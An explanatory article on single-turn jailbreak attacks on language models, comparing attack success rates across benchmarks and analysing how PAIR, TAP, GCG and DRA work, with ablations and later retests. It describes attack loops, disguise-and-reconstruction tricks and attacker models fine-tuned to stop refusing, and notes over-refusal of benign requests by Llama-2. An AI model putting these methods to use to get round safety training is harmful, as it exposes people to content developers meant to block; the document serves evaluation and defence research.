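# Single-turn jailbreak attacks on language models and how to compare their success rates

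## What is a single-turn jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. A single-turn jailbreak fits the whole attack into one message. Researchers write such prompts to find weaknesses before other people exploit them, and they usually report how often each method works as an attack success rate (ASR). In its simplest form, the ASR is the percentage of harmful requests in a test on which the attack succeeds.

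### Refusal training

Developers train a language model on internet text, some of it objectionable, and then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant. Part of the fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

Models usually refuse plain harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) sent 388 harmful requests to commercial models with no attack. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them, GPT-4 with 8.0% and Claude 2 with none. They then added a single machine-generated string to the end of the same requests. GPT-3.5's rate rose to 47.4% and GPT-4's to 29.1%, while Claude 2's reached only 1.8%.

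A bit of extra text can matter so much partly because refusal training depends heavily on how a prompt reads. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that this training treats safety as a yes-or-no decision, in which the model complies if the prompt looks safe and refuses if it doesn't. They compare two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. A jailbreak writer keeps the request and changes the words around it, looking for a version the model will answer.

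For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a partial answer that stays general can still get a good one. The team compared two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new training improved safety on prompts whose intent was unclear and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. It also makes jailbreaks harder to count, because a model trained this way may reply politely and at length without revealing anything harmful.

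### One message, but perhaps many attempts

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search problem:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

Here *P* is the prompt, and LLM is the target, the model or deployed system under attack. *G* is the goal, one harmful request from a test set in its original wording. JUDGE is the person, rule or other model that decides whether the target's answer counts as a success. Many attacks also use an attacker model, a second language model that writes or revises the prompts. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes test software in which the attacker, the target, the judge and any defense placed around the target are separate parts, so that a researcher can swap one and hold the rest fixed.

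A jailbreak is single-turn if the target receives just one user message, with no earlier exchange, when the attack works. The formula includes only that one prompt, but it doesn't limit how many others the attacker may have tried first. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, may still come before the user message, but under JailbreakBench's rules the attacker may not change it.

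PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is a single-turn attack, even though it can query the target many times. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced the attack, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and tries again, with up to 90 target calls per goal in the main experiments. The attacker model keeps the history of its attempts, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. A prompt that succeeds should therefore also work in an empty chat window, allowing for some randomness in the target's answers.

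Papers classify PAIR differently. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists it among multi-turn attacks, treating each refinement as a step in an adversarial conversation. That is a fair description of the attacker's side, but the target never sees more than one message in a conversation. The PAIR paper names multi-turn conversations as future work. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mark the multi-turn attacks in their catalog with an asterisk, and PAIR has none.

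In a true multi-turn attack, the earlier messages and answers stay in the target's context and the attack depends on them. Crescendo, for example, starts with innocuous requests and escalates, so that no single message looks dangerous. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts that seem benign in isolation can work as attacks inside a conversation, and that success rises with the number of turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns, against 35% for a single turn. Some of that gap may come from the attacker getting five answers instead of one, rather than from the conversation itself.

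*SEMA*, a paper on training multi-turn attackers, treats single-turn attacks as a special case of multi-turn ones. That is correct by definition, because a conversation can be one message long, but in practice the two place different demands on a defense. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one turn. The attacks also differ in the effort they take. According to *M2S* (2025), the strongest multi-turn jailbreaks need expert human work, while single-turn prompts are easy to send in bulk. A low single-turn ASR is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a skilled person over a long conversation.

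### Black-box and white-box access, and GCG

A black-box attack uses only the target's inputs and outputs, which is all that an ordinary customer of GPT or Claude can get. A white-box attack also uses the model's weights or its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. The attacker therefore needs an open-weight model that runs on their own hardware, such as Vicuna or Meta's Llama-2. Some attacks fall between these categories. JailbreakBench's public leaderboard separately labels attacks that read the probabilities a target assigns to its next tokens, the word fragments from which models build text.

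Zou and colleagues generated the added string in their experiment with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method that was the baseline for PAIR and several other early attacks. GCG appends a string of tokens to the goal and searches for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will continue. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for tokens in the string, tests a random batch of single swaps, and keeps the best one.

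With the settings in the PAIR paper, 500 steps of 512 candidates each, GCG uses about 256,000 queries per goal, and the resulting strings often make no sense to a human reader. GCG cannot run directly on a closed model because the attacker has no access to its gradients. Zou and colleagues instead used transfer, finding strings on open-weight models and then sending them to GPT and Claude. PAIR, DRA, DeepInception and the multi-stage prompts are black-box attacks, so they can run directly on closed models.

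### AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench

An ASR also depends on which goals go into the test, and three public sets supply most of them.

Zou and colleagues made AdvBench to evaluate GCG. They describe 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. The behaviors are the relevant part for jailbreak papers, and the version now in use has 520 of them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) lists their themes as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation, and notes that 129 ask for executable code. The instructions do not include an attack. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sends all 520 to a model unchanged to measure how often it complies without one.

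AdvBench's main flaw is that many of its goals are duplicates of one another, so an attack that happens to work on a much-repeated request is counted as successful several times. For this reason, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on a subset of 50 AdvBench goals that they considered representative. The smaller set makes the ASR less precise, since each goal is worth two percentage points.

HarmBench is broader. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, and then wrote by hand 510 behaviors that break laws or widely held norms. Of these, 400 are text only:

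- 200 standard requests, modeled on earlier sets such as AdvBench
- 100 requests for copyrighted material
- 100 contextual requests, each of which comes with a passage of background that the answer has to use

The other 110 HarmBench behaviors include an image. A search engine is little help with the contextual requests, which ask about a specific document the user has supplied. They therefore address a common complaint about jailbreak tests, that a search engine would turn up the same information. HarmBench also sets aside 100 behaviors for development and keeps 410 for the final test, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defense on those 410.

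JailbreakBench, from a team that includes several of the people behind PAIR, is a smaller benchmark of 100 harmful goals, with ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. In the JailbreakBench paper, Chao and colleagues report that 55% of the goals are new, 18% come from AdvBench, and 27% come from HarmBench and a related competition. They checked that each goal is unique and that a model could fulfill it in text.

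They also paired every harmful goal with a benign one on the same topic, which helps in interpreting a low ASR. Vicuna refused 9% of the benign requests, while Llama-2 refused more than 60%. Three of the four attacks in the same paper scored 3% or less against Llama-2, and some of that apparent robustness may be overcaution.

### Sorting attacks by search and carrier

Dozens of attacks have been published. Fang and colleagues classify each one by its search, meaning how the attack finds its prompt, and by its carrier, meaning the form in which the prompt wraps the request.

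They distinguish four kinds of search. Single-pass construction builds only one prompt, though it may use a helper model to do so. Stochastic sampling draws many independent variants and keeps one that works. Stateful selection adapts each attempt using its own records but not the target's responses. Victim-in-the-loop optimization ("victim" is their word for the target) repeatedly queries the target and revises the prompt based on the answers.

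The carriers fall into five classes. Linguistic reframing rewords the request, for example by changing its tense. A contextual wrapper puts it inside a story, a role or a document to analyze. A formal wrapper turns it into code, a query or other structured text. Obfuscation and reconstruction scrambles or masks the request, so the target must recover it. The fifth class covers attacks that choose among several disguises or combine them.

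The thirty attacks that Fang and colleagues labeled include PAIR, DeepInception (which wraps the request in nested fiction), and ReNeLLM (a multi-stage method that rewrites the request and then nests it inside another task). The thirty do not include DRA (Disguise and Reconstruction Attack) or M2S (a multi-stage method that folds a multi-turn attack into one structured message), so the table applies the published definitions to those two.

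| Attack | Search | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Victim-in-the-loop | Contextual wrapper |
| DRA | Single-pass if run once; victim-in-the-loop if it retries using the target's answers | Obfuscation and reconstruction |
| DeepInception | Single-pass | Contextual wrapper |
| ReNeLLM (multi-stage) | Stochastic sampling | Contextual wrapper |
| M2S (multi-stage) | Single-pass | Formal wrapper |

The labels are coarse. PAIR's attacker model uses role-play, which fits "contextual wrapper" well enough, but its instructions also cover logical arguments and appeals to authority, which fit less well. Separating search from carrier still helps readers avoid misinterpreting comparisons. PAIR and DeepInception share a carrier class, but DeepInception builds one prompt per goal while PAIR may try 90. If PAIR has a higher success rate, its prompts may be better, or it may have had more tries.

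## How does PAIR search for a jailbreak, and how well did it work?

PAIR automates the way people wrote most readable jailbreaks, which was to try a wording, look at the refusal and try another. GCG had already removed that labor, but its strings were unreadable and took a lot of computation to find. Chao and colleagues wanted prompts in ordinary language without the human effort, so they had a second language model do the writing and revising. They took its tactics from social engineering, which means talking people into things they should refuse.

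### The loop

The attacker model begins with a long set of instructions. These contain the goal, explain the task and the output format, and give examples of useful revisions. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, *P*.
2. The target receives *P* as the first message of a new conversation and generates an answer, *R*.
3. The judge reads both and gives a score, *S*.
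4. If the score marks a jailbreak, the search stops and returns *P*. Otherwise *P*, *R* and *S* go into the attacker model's history, and it writes a new prompt.

One round looks like this in the paper's notation, where *C* is the attacker model's history and $q_A$ and $q_T$ are the probability distributions from which the attacker model and the target draw their text:

$$P \sim q_A(C), \qquad R \sim q_T(P), \qquad S = \mathrm{JUDGE}(P, R), \qquad C \leftarrow C + [P, R, S]$$

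Since *R* depends only on the latest *P*, the target has no way to notice that someone has been rewording the same request.

In each round, the attacker model writes two pieces of text. The first, which Chao and colleagues call the improvement, is a few sentences on what went wrong last time and what to change. The second is the new prompt, which is the only part sent to the target. In one example from the paper, the goal was to get Claude 2 to write a phishing email. The first prompt failed, the attacker model switched to a hypothetical scenario, and the second prompt worked.

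The judge both steers the search and decides the final result. PAIR stops and records a success if the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a jailbreak, and it keeps searching and makes more calls to the target if the judge misses a real one. The first version of the paper, from 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge, which rated answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The revised version of July 2024 compared six judges and switched to Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight safety classifier.

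### Streams, depth and the "twenty queries"

Chao and colleagues call one run of the loop a stream. PAIR runs *N* streams at once, each for at most *K* rounds, so it calls the target at most *N* × *K* times per goal. A larger *K* gives the attacker model more chances to build on what it has learned, and a larger *N* gives it more fresh starts. The 2023 experiments used 20 streams of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 60 calls. The 2024 experiments used 30 streams of the same length, which raised the maximum to 90.

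The "twenty queries" in the title is an average over only the goals on which PAIR succeeded. In the 2023 experiments, PAIR broke GPT-4 on 62% of 50 goals, with an average of 16.6 queries per success. It used the full 60 queries on each of the other 19 goals and failed. Including those failures raises the average to about 33 queries per goal. PAIR broke Claude 2 on only three of the 50 goals. The published average for Claude 2 is 17.7 queries, but the average over all 50 goals is about 57.

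In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) reran PAIR and averaged its queries over every goal, including those where PAIR failed, because someone attacking a new set of requests would have to make those queries too. On GPT-4, PAIR averaged 39.6 queries per goal and succeeded on 60% of goals. On Llama-2, it never succeeded in their runs, so the average was 60.0, the entire budget. "Queries per success" describes how quickly PAIR finds the jailbreaks it finds, but it is a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a hard target takes. The figure can even be low for a hard target, because PAIR succeeds only on the few easiest goals.

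### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Chao and colleagues ran two main sets of direct attacks. The 2023 set used their 50 AdvBench goals, with Vicuna as the attacker model. The 2024 set used the 100 harmful goals of JailbreakBench and a stronger attacker, Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

In both, the target ran at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. Its answers also stopped after 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The judge therefore scored only the start of longer answers, which often didn't show whether the rest would contain anything useful.

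| Target | ASR, 50 AdvBench goals (2023) | Queries per success (2023) | ASR, 100 JailbreakBench goals (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Gemini-Pro | not run | not run | 73% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | not run |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 48% |
| Llama-2 | 10% | 33.8 | 4% |
| Claude 1 and Claude 2 | 6% each | 28.0 and 17.7 | 0 to 3% |

(An appendix to the revised paper repeats the PaLM-2 figures under the heading "Gemini", which looks like a labeling mistake.)

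The goals, the attacker model, the judge and the number of streams all changed between the two experiments, so the lower rates in the 2024 column don't show that the models had become safer. The order of the targets is more informative because it hardly changed. PAIR jailbroke Vicuna almost every time, the GPT models about half the time or a little more, and Llama-2 and Claude very rarely.

Even so, a low score against PAIR doesn't show that a model resists attacks in general. GCG broke Llama-2 on 54% of the AdvBench goals, while PAIR broke it on 10%. Chao and colleagues suggest that Meta's extensive safety fine-tuning had made Llama-2 resistant to attacks in ordinary language. Some of that resistance may just be the overcaution that JailbreakBench later measured. PAIR was faster than GCG, taking about five minutes per goal instead of about 150.

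### Do the prompts work on other models?

Chao and colleagues also tested transfer by taking prompts that had succeeded on one model in the 2023 experiments and sending them to the others. Each percentage below is the share of those prompts that also worked on the new target.

| Prompts found by | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 and 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 60% | 3% | 43% | – | 0% | 27% |
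| PAIR on Vicuna | – | 0% | 12% | 6% | 0% | 18% |
| GCG on Vicuna | – | 0% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

Prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 transferred far better than prompts that jailbroke Vicuna. A likely reason is that weak prompts can jailbreak Vicuna, so success against it is poor evidence that a prompt will work on other models. There is also a selection effect, because PAIR succeeded on every goal with Vicuna, while the GPT-4 row includes only the 30 or so goals on which PAIR jailbroke GPT-4, and those may be easy goals on any model. Mehrotra and colleagues raise this possibility about PAIR's transfer results in their own experiments.

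Chao and colleagues argue that PAIR outperforms GCG because meaningful prompts exploit weaknesses that language models share, since they all learn from similar text-prediction tasks. They add that companies may already have patched their models against GCG's strings. The table only modestly supports the first explanation. The success rates of PAIR's Vicuna prompts and GCG's differ by two percentage points on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or one prompt out of about 50, and only PaLM-2 shows a clear difference.

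### Which parts of PAIR matter?

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Chao and colleagues ran three ablations on the attacker side, using PaLM-2 as the target and the same 50 goals. The full method, with Vicuna as the attacker model, had a 72% success rate.

- With GPT-3.5 as the attacker model, the rate fell to 58%.
- Without the written improvement, it fell to 56%.
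- Without the examples in the instructions, it was 70%, but the queries per success rose from 14.6 to 21.3.

The second result suggests that making the attacker model reason about its failures helps, though the drop is only eight goals. Rerunning the same method can also change the success rate. In the 2024 version, the default setup reaches 88% in the main results and 93% in one ablation.

The first result is odd because GPT-3.5 was the more capable model. Chao and colleagues offer three possible reasons: Vicuna has fewer safeguards and is more willing to use unethical tactics, it may follow the instructions more faithfully, and an open-weight model gives the researcher more control over the output format. Later work supports the first reason. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on about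 1,500 harmful examples so that they would stop refusing to act as attackers, then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Once the attackers stopped refusing, their average success rose almost linearly with their score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each pair, the researchers kept the best result from four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, so the trend may not hold equally for each attack.

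PAIR's success rate can depend heavily on the attacker model. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR against Llama-3-8B on 50 HarmBench goals. It succeeded on 20% of them with Vicuna as the attacker model and on 66% with Mixtral. A PAIR score reflects both the attacker and the target, so it can't be interpreted without knowing which model wrote the prompts.

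### Does refinement help, or just more tries?

By default, PAIR puts most of its budget into starting new streams rather than refining existing ones. Chao and colleagues based this choice on another ablation, in which Vicuna attacked GPT-3.5 on thirty goals, with streams up to eight rounds deep. The first and second rounds were the most likely to produce a jailbreak, a depth of two was the most efficient, and further rounds added less and less. At depths above 50, performance got worse because the attacker model could get stuck repeating itself.

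Later rounds would produce fewer successes even if refinement were improving the prompts, because the goals still unsolved after two rounds are the harder ones. A better test of refinement is to compare it with simply drawing new prompts. Data from *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) allow a rough version of this test. They ran PAIR with only one stream, at depths of one to three, on 100 HarmBench goals. With PAIR's instructions for appeals to authority, the success rate on Mistral-7B was 24% at depth one, 47% at depth two and 69% at depth three.

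Suppose instead that the attacker had made three unrelated attempts, each with a 24% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^3 \approx 56\%$$

The true figure for unrelated attempts would be even lower, because some goals are easier than others and repeated attempts would often succeed on the same easy goals. PAIR's 69% is well above that, so refinement probably helped on Mistral-7B. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the same instructions gave 35% at depth one and 75% at depth three. The formula gives 73% for depth three, so extra tries could account for nearly all of the gain. These estimates are rough because each run had 100 goals, but they suggest that the value of refinement depends on the target.

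Variety among the streams also seems to matter. The 2024 version of PAIR has three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority. Chao and colleagues had the most success with role-play, whereas Maple and colleagues did best with authority. The three sets also succeeded on different goals. At depth three on Mistral-7B, no set alone succeeded on more than 69% of the goals, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Using all three took up to nine target calls instead of three, but the improvement is still a good reason to vary the instructions across streams.

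Running PAIR for many more rounds helped little, even with a better attacker model. Sabbaghi and colleagues extended it to 15 rounds, with Mixtral attacking Llama-2, and it found only two more jailbreaks after the third round, or 11% of its total. They noticed that after a few refusals the attacker model tended to drift from the original goal and write prompts that the target would answer but that no longer asked for anything harmful. Their own attack, which also measures how likely the target is to begin with an agreeing phrase, found 37% of its jailbreaks after round three. Longer searches can therefore be useful, but a refusal alone gives the attacker model little information about how to improve its prompt. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. PAIR still succeeded in 7.66% of attempts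 and TAP in 8.52%, mostly within the first few refinement steps.

### How TAP changes the loop

Mehrotra and colleagues designed TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the best-known extension of PAIR, to fix two problems they saw when running PAIR. Many streams opened with nearly identical strategies, since every stream starts from the same empty history. Most of the attacker model's prompts were also off-topic, meaning that the request had drifted from the goal. Sending these prompts to the target wasted calls, because even a full answer wouldn't be a jailbreak for that goal.

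TAP replaces PAIR's separate streams with a tree of prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. **Branch.** For every prompt still in the tree, the attacker model writes several revisions.
2. **Prune the off-topic ones.** An evaluator model compares each revision with the goal and discards those that ask for something else, before they reach the target.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores the answers. If one is a jailbreak, the search ends.
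4. **Prune the weak ones.** If too many prompts remain, TAP keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round.

Each branch has its own history, so different lines of attack can develop in parallel. Mehrotra and colleagues used four revisions per prompt, kept at most ten prompts per round, and allowed ten rounds. PAIR with a single stream is the special case with one revision per prompt and no pruning.

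Discarding off-topic prompts also helps keep later prompts on topic. The attacker model was more likely to stray when the previous prompt in its history had strayed, even though it had seen that prompt fail.

An ablation on GPT-4-Turbo tested the two changes separately. The full method reached 84% with an average of 22.5 target calls per goal. Without the off-topic check, it reached 72% and needed 55.4 calls. Without branching, it needed 33.1 calls and reached 48%, close to the 44% that PAIR scored on the same model. Branching therefore accounts for most of the higher success rate, and the off-topic check for most of the reduction in calls. The check also helps the success rate somewhat, because off-topic prompts can otherwise fill the ten places and push out useful ones.

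In the TAP paper's main comparison, which used the same 50 AdvBench goals as Chao and colleagues, TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every target. It reached 90% against PAIR's 60% on GPT-4, 96% against 81% on Gemini-Pro, and 60% against 24% on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. TAP also made fewer calls on most targets, but on Claude 3 Opus it averaged 116.2 against PAIR's 55.0. TAP could make up to 400 calls on a goal and PAIR only 60, so on hard targets the comparison partly reflects TAP's higher limit. The counts of target calls also exclude the evaluator's work. TAP's off-topic check requires extra calls to GPT-4, which cost money, although an attacker mainly worried about being noticed by the target's provider may not mind them.

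TAP's advantage also depends on a capable attacker model. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B, a variant of TAP scored 76% and PAIR scored 66% when Mixtral wrote the prompts. With Vicuna as the attacker, the TAP variant scored 18% and PAIR scored 20%.

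## Why does DRA hide a request and have the model rebuild it?

DRA is based on a theory of why models refuse, whereas PAIR works without one. In *Making Them Ask and Answer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful text in the user's message, but gives it little practice at refusing once harmful text appears in its own answer. DRA therefore disguises the request and has the model write it out again as part of the answer.

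### Two positions for harmful text

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with special markers separating the user's message from the answer. It chooses each new token based on everything before it, including the part of the answer it has already written. The markers let the model treat the same words differently depending on who appears to have written them.

According to Liu and colleagues, harmful requests appear almost only in the user's messages during the usual kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate safe replies to harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which by that stage are rarely harmful. Direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. The worse answer may be harmful, but neither answer contains harmful text followed by a refusal.

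*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives much the same explanation. People writing example answers have no natural reason to begin helping with something harmful and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Liu and colleagues put their hypothesis as a pair of inequalities. Let *x* be a conversation with harmful text in the user's message, and *x′* the same conversation with that text in the model's answer. Let π(*d* | *x*) be the probability that the model continues with the response *d*. Then:

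$$\pi(d \mid x) > \pi(d \mid x') \quad \text{for every refusal } d$$

$$\pi(d \mid x) < \pi(d \mid x') \quad \text{for every cooperative response } d$$

The inequalities mean that the model is less likely to refuse, and more likely to help, when the harmful text is in its own answer. They describe only behavior. The claim that a gap in the training data causes this behavior is separate, and Liu and colleagues could test it only indirectly because they had no access to the developers' training process.

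### Disguise, reconstruction and context manipulation

DRA has three components:

- **Disguise** makes the request hard to recognize as harmful in the user's message, but leaves enough information for the model to recover it.
- **Reconstruction** has the model recover the request and state it, which moves the harmful text into the answer.
- **Context manipulation** steers the opening of the answer, so that the rebuilt request leads into help and not into a warning.

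Liu and colleagues took the idea from shellcode, malicious code that attackers scramble to evade detection and that recovers its function when it runs. DRA builds its prompts by fixed rules, without an attacker model, so producing them takes little compute.

A disguise can fail by making the request too hard to read or by leaving the harm too easy to recognize. Replacing DRA's disguise with standard character encodings cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 93.3% to below 10%, mostly because the model misread the request. Persuasive rewriting kept the request readable, but models recognized the harm more often, and the rate was 72.5%.

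### Results on the models of 2023

The test set had 120 harmful questions, 80% from public sources and the rest written by experts. With no attack, GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered none of them, GPT-3.5 answered 0.8% and Vicuna 15.8%.

An answer had to pass three checks to count as a success. It could not contain any phrase from a list of common refusals, it had to repeat more than half the words of the question, and HarmBench's classifier had to mark it as harmful. Liu and colleagues found some real successes that failed these checks, so they call their rates a lower bound.

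| Target | DRA: ASR | DRA: queries per success | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 2.3 | 95.8% | 12.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.2% | 4.2 | 2.5% | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 API | 93.3% | 2.4 | 62.5% | 17.5 |
| GPT-4 API | 89.2% | 2.4 | 63.3% | 19.7 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 91.1% | 3.8 | not run | not run |

As in the PAIR paper, the query counts cover only successful attacks. The researchers went through the steps by hand on the chatbot's website. No whole number of successes out of 120 gives 91.1%, so they probably used a different number of questions for the chatbot.

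The word-overlap check could favor DRA, because DRA's answers restate the question by design. It doesn't seem to have hurt PAIR much, though, since PAIR's scores on the two GPT models are close to those in its own paper. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge DRA's answers with PAIR's scoring method, which lowered DRA's success rate on the GPT-4 API only slightly, to 86.7%.

The disguise also worked against three of four separate defenses. Liu and colleagues tested the defenses on 83 prompts that had jailbroken Llama-2. OpenAI's moderation service, a filter for unusual text, and a method that randomly deletes parts of the prompt each let through at least 98.8% of them. The fourth defense, Bergeron, uses a second model to check both prompts and answers. It stopped all 83 but took about 43 seconds per prompt.

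### Does the evidence support the hypothesis?

To test the inequalities, Liu and colleagues placed the same harmful text before or after the marker that ends the user's message to Llama-2, then measured how likely the model was to give a fixed refusal or a fixed cooperative reply. When the text came after the marker, as part of the model's answer, the refusal became less likely for every request, as predicted, but the cooperative reply became more likely for only about half. More cases fit the prediction when an agreeing phrase introduced the harmful text, but those cases are weaker evidence about safety training because agreement tends to lead to more agreement in any kind of writing.

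Two other measurements on Llama-2 are harder to interpret. The model assigned most harmful requests a lower probability in its answer than in the user's message, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that such requests rarely appeared in answers in its training data. But they measured only harmful requests, and a harmless request would also be out of place in a model's answer. The model also gave harmful text roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times as much attention in its answer as in the user's message, meaning that the text had more influence on the words it generated next. It did so for refusals as well as for cooperative replies, so extra attention doesn't by itself explain weaker refusal.

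The researchers next tested how position affects the attack itself, using five open-weight models. They added the harmful opening that DRA tries to produce either to the start of the model's answer or to the end of the user's message. In separate ablations, they removed each of DRA's components. The table gives the success rate in each condition.

| Model | Full DRA | Opening added to answer | Opening added to user's message | No disguise | No reconstruction | No context manipulation |
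|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 82.5% | 52.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama-2 | 69.2% | 75.8% | 9.2% | 0% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 94.1% | 97.5% | 56.7% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 17.5% |
| Zephyr | 95.8% | 99.2% | 71.6% | 84.1% | 61.7% | 85.0% |
| Mixtral | 90.8% | 93.3% | 64.1% | 24.2% | 65.8% | 28.3% |

Every model was more vulnerable when the opening was in the answer than when it was in the user's message. On Llama-2, the rates were 75.8% and 9.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the weakness they describe. But the added text states the harmful task in plain words, so putting it in the user's message also undoes the disguise. The drop may only mean that DRA needs its disguise, which the ablation on Llama-2 already shows. Liu and colleagues also point out that the models with the highest rates in the answer condition were the most vulnerable to DRA, but this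 is unsurprising because both conditions used the same DRA prompts.

The reconstruction ablation tests the hypothesis most directly because it stops the model from writing the request into its answer. Success fell on all five models but stayed above 50% on four. Liu and colleagues attributed many of the failures to the model misunderstanding the request rather than refusing it. If so, writing out the request helps partly by keeping the model on task, which is unrelated to weak refusal. Removing reconstruction lowered success the most only on Zephyr. Removing the disguise had the largest effect on Llama-2 and Mixtral, and removing context manipulation had the largest effect on Vicuna and Mistral.

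Llama-2's system prompt also had a large effect. Replacing Meta's long, strict prompt with a one-line version raised DRA's success rate from 69.2% to 94.2%, with no change to the model's training. The experiments are good evidence that DRA worked on these models and that Llama-2 refuses less readily when harmful text is in its answer. They don't show that this weaker tendency to refuse is the main reason DRA works, or that a gap in the training data causes it.

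### Later tests of DRA

DRA has done much worse in other researchers' tests. Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, ran it on JailbreakBench's 100 goals as a baseline for their own attack. Its success rate was 57% on GPT-3.5 and 35% on GPT-4, far below the original rates. On newer models, the rate was 83% on GLM-4-Plus, 51% on DeepSeek-V3, 42% on Llama-3.1-8B, 5% on GPT-4o and 0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

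DRA also scored 0% on Vicuna-13B, where Liu and colleagues had reported 100%. A difference in setup, or a failure by the model to follow the DRA prompts, seems more plausible than strong refusal, because PAIR reached 76% on Vicuna in the same test. Similar problems could have lowered DRA's other scores. Its 5% on GPT-4o is also weak evidence that OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem, because other disguise attacks reached up to 98% on that model in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which allowed 36 attempts per goal.

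*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. It listed the specific facts and steps that a useful harmful answer to each question would need, then scored answers by the share they contained. DRA averaged 27.8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 26.2% on GPT-3.5, 5.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.5% on Llama-2-7B and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are average completeness scores, so they can't be compared directly with an ASR. The paper also found that DRA's answers tended to concentrate on rebuilding the question instead of providing harmful content. The reconstruction step may therefore help an answer look like a success while leaving less room for useful content.

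None of these retests includes a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence is for the wider class of obfuscation attacks, which had an average success rate of 26.0% on GPT-5.1 in Fang and colleagues' tests.

### Training models to refuse partway through an answer

If the hypothesis is right, a model trained to refuse after harmful text should be harder to jailbreak. Liu and colleagues suggested such training but didn't try it. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) tried it with a method called DeRTa. The paper first measured where refusals begin under six kinds of attack. Of 480 refusals by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 478 began within the first five tokens of the answer. For the 70B version, 441 of 443 did.

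DeRTa changes training in two ways. Some examples start with a random-length piece of a harmful answer and then switch to a safe reply. The method also trains the model to predict a refusal word at every position in a harmful answer, so it learns to stop at any point. The harmful words serve only as context, and the model isn't trained to produce them.

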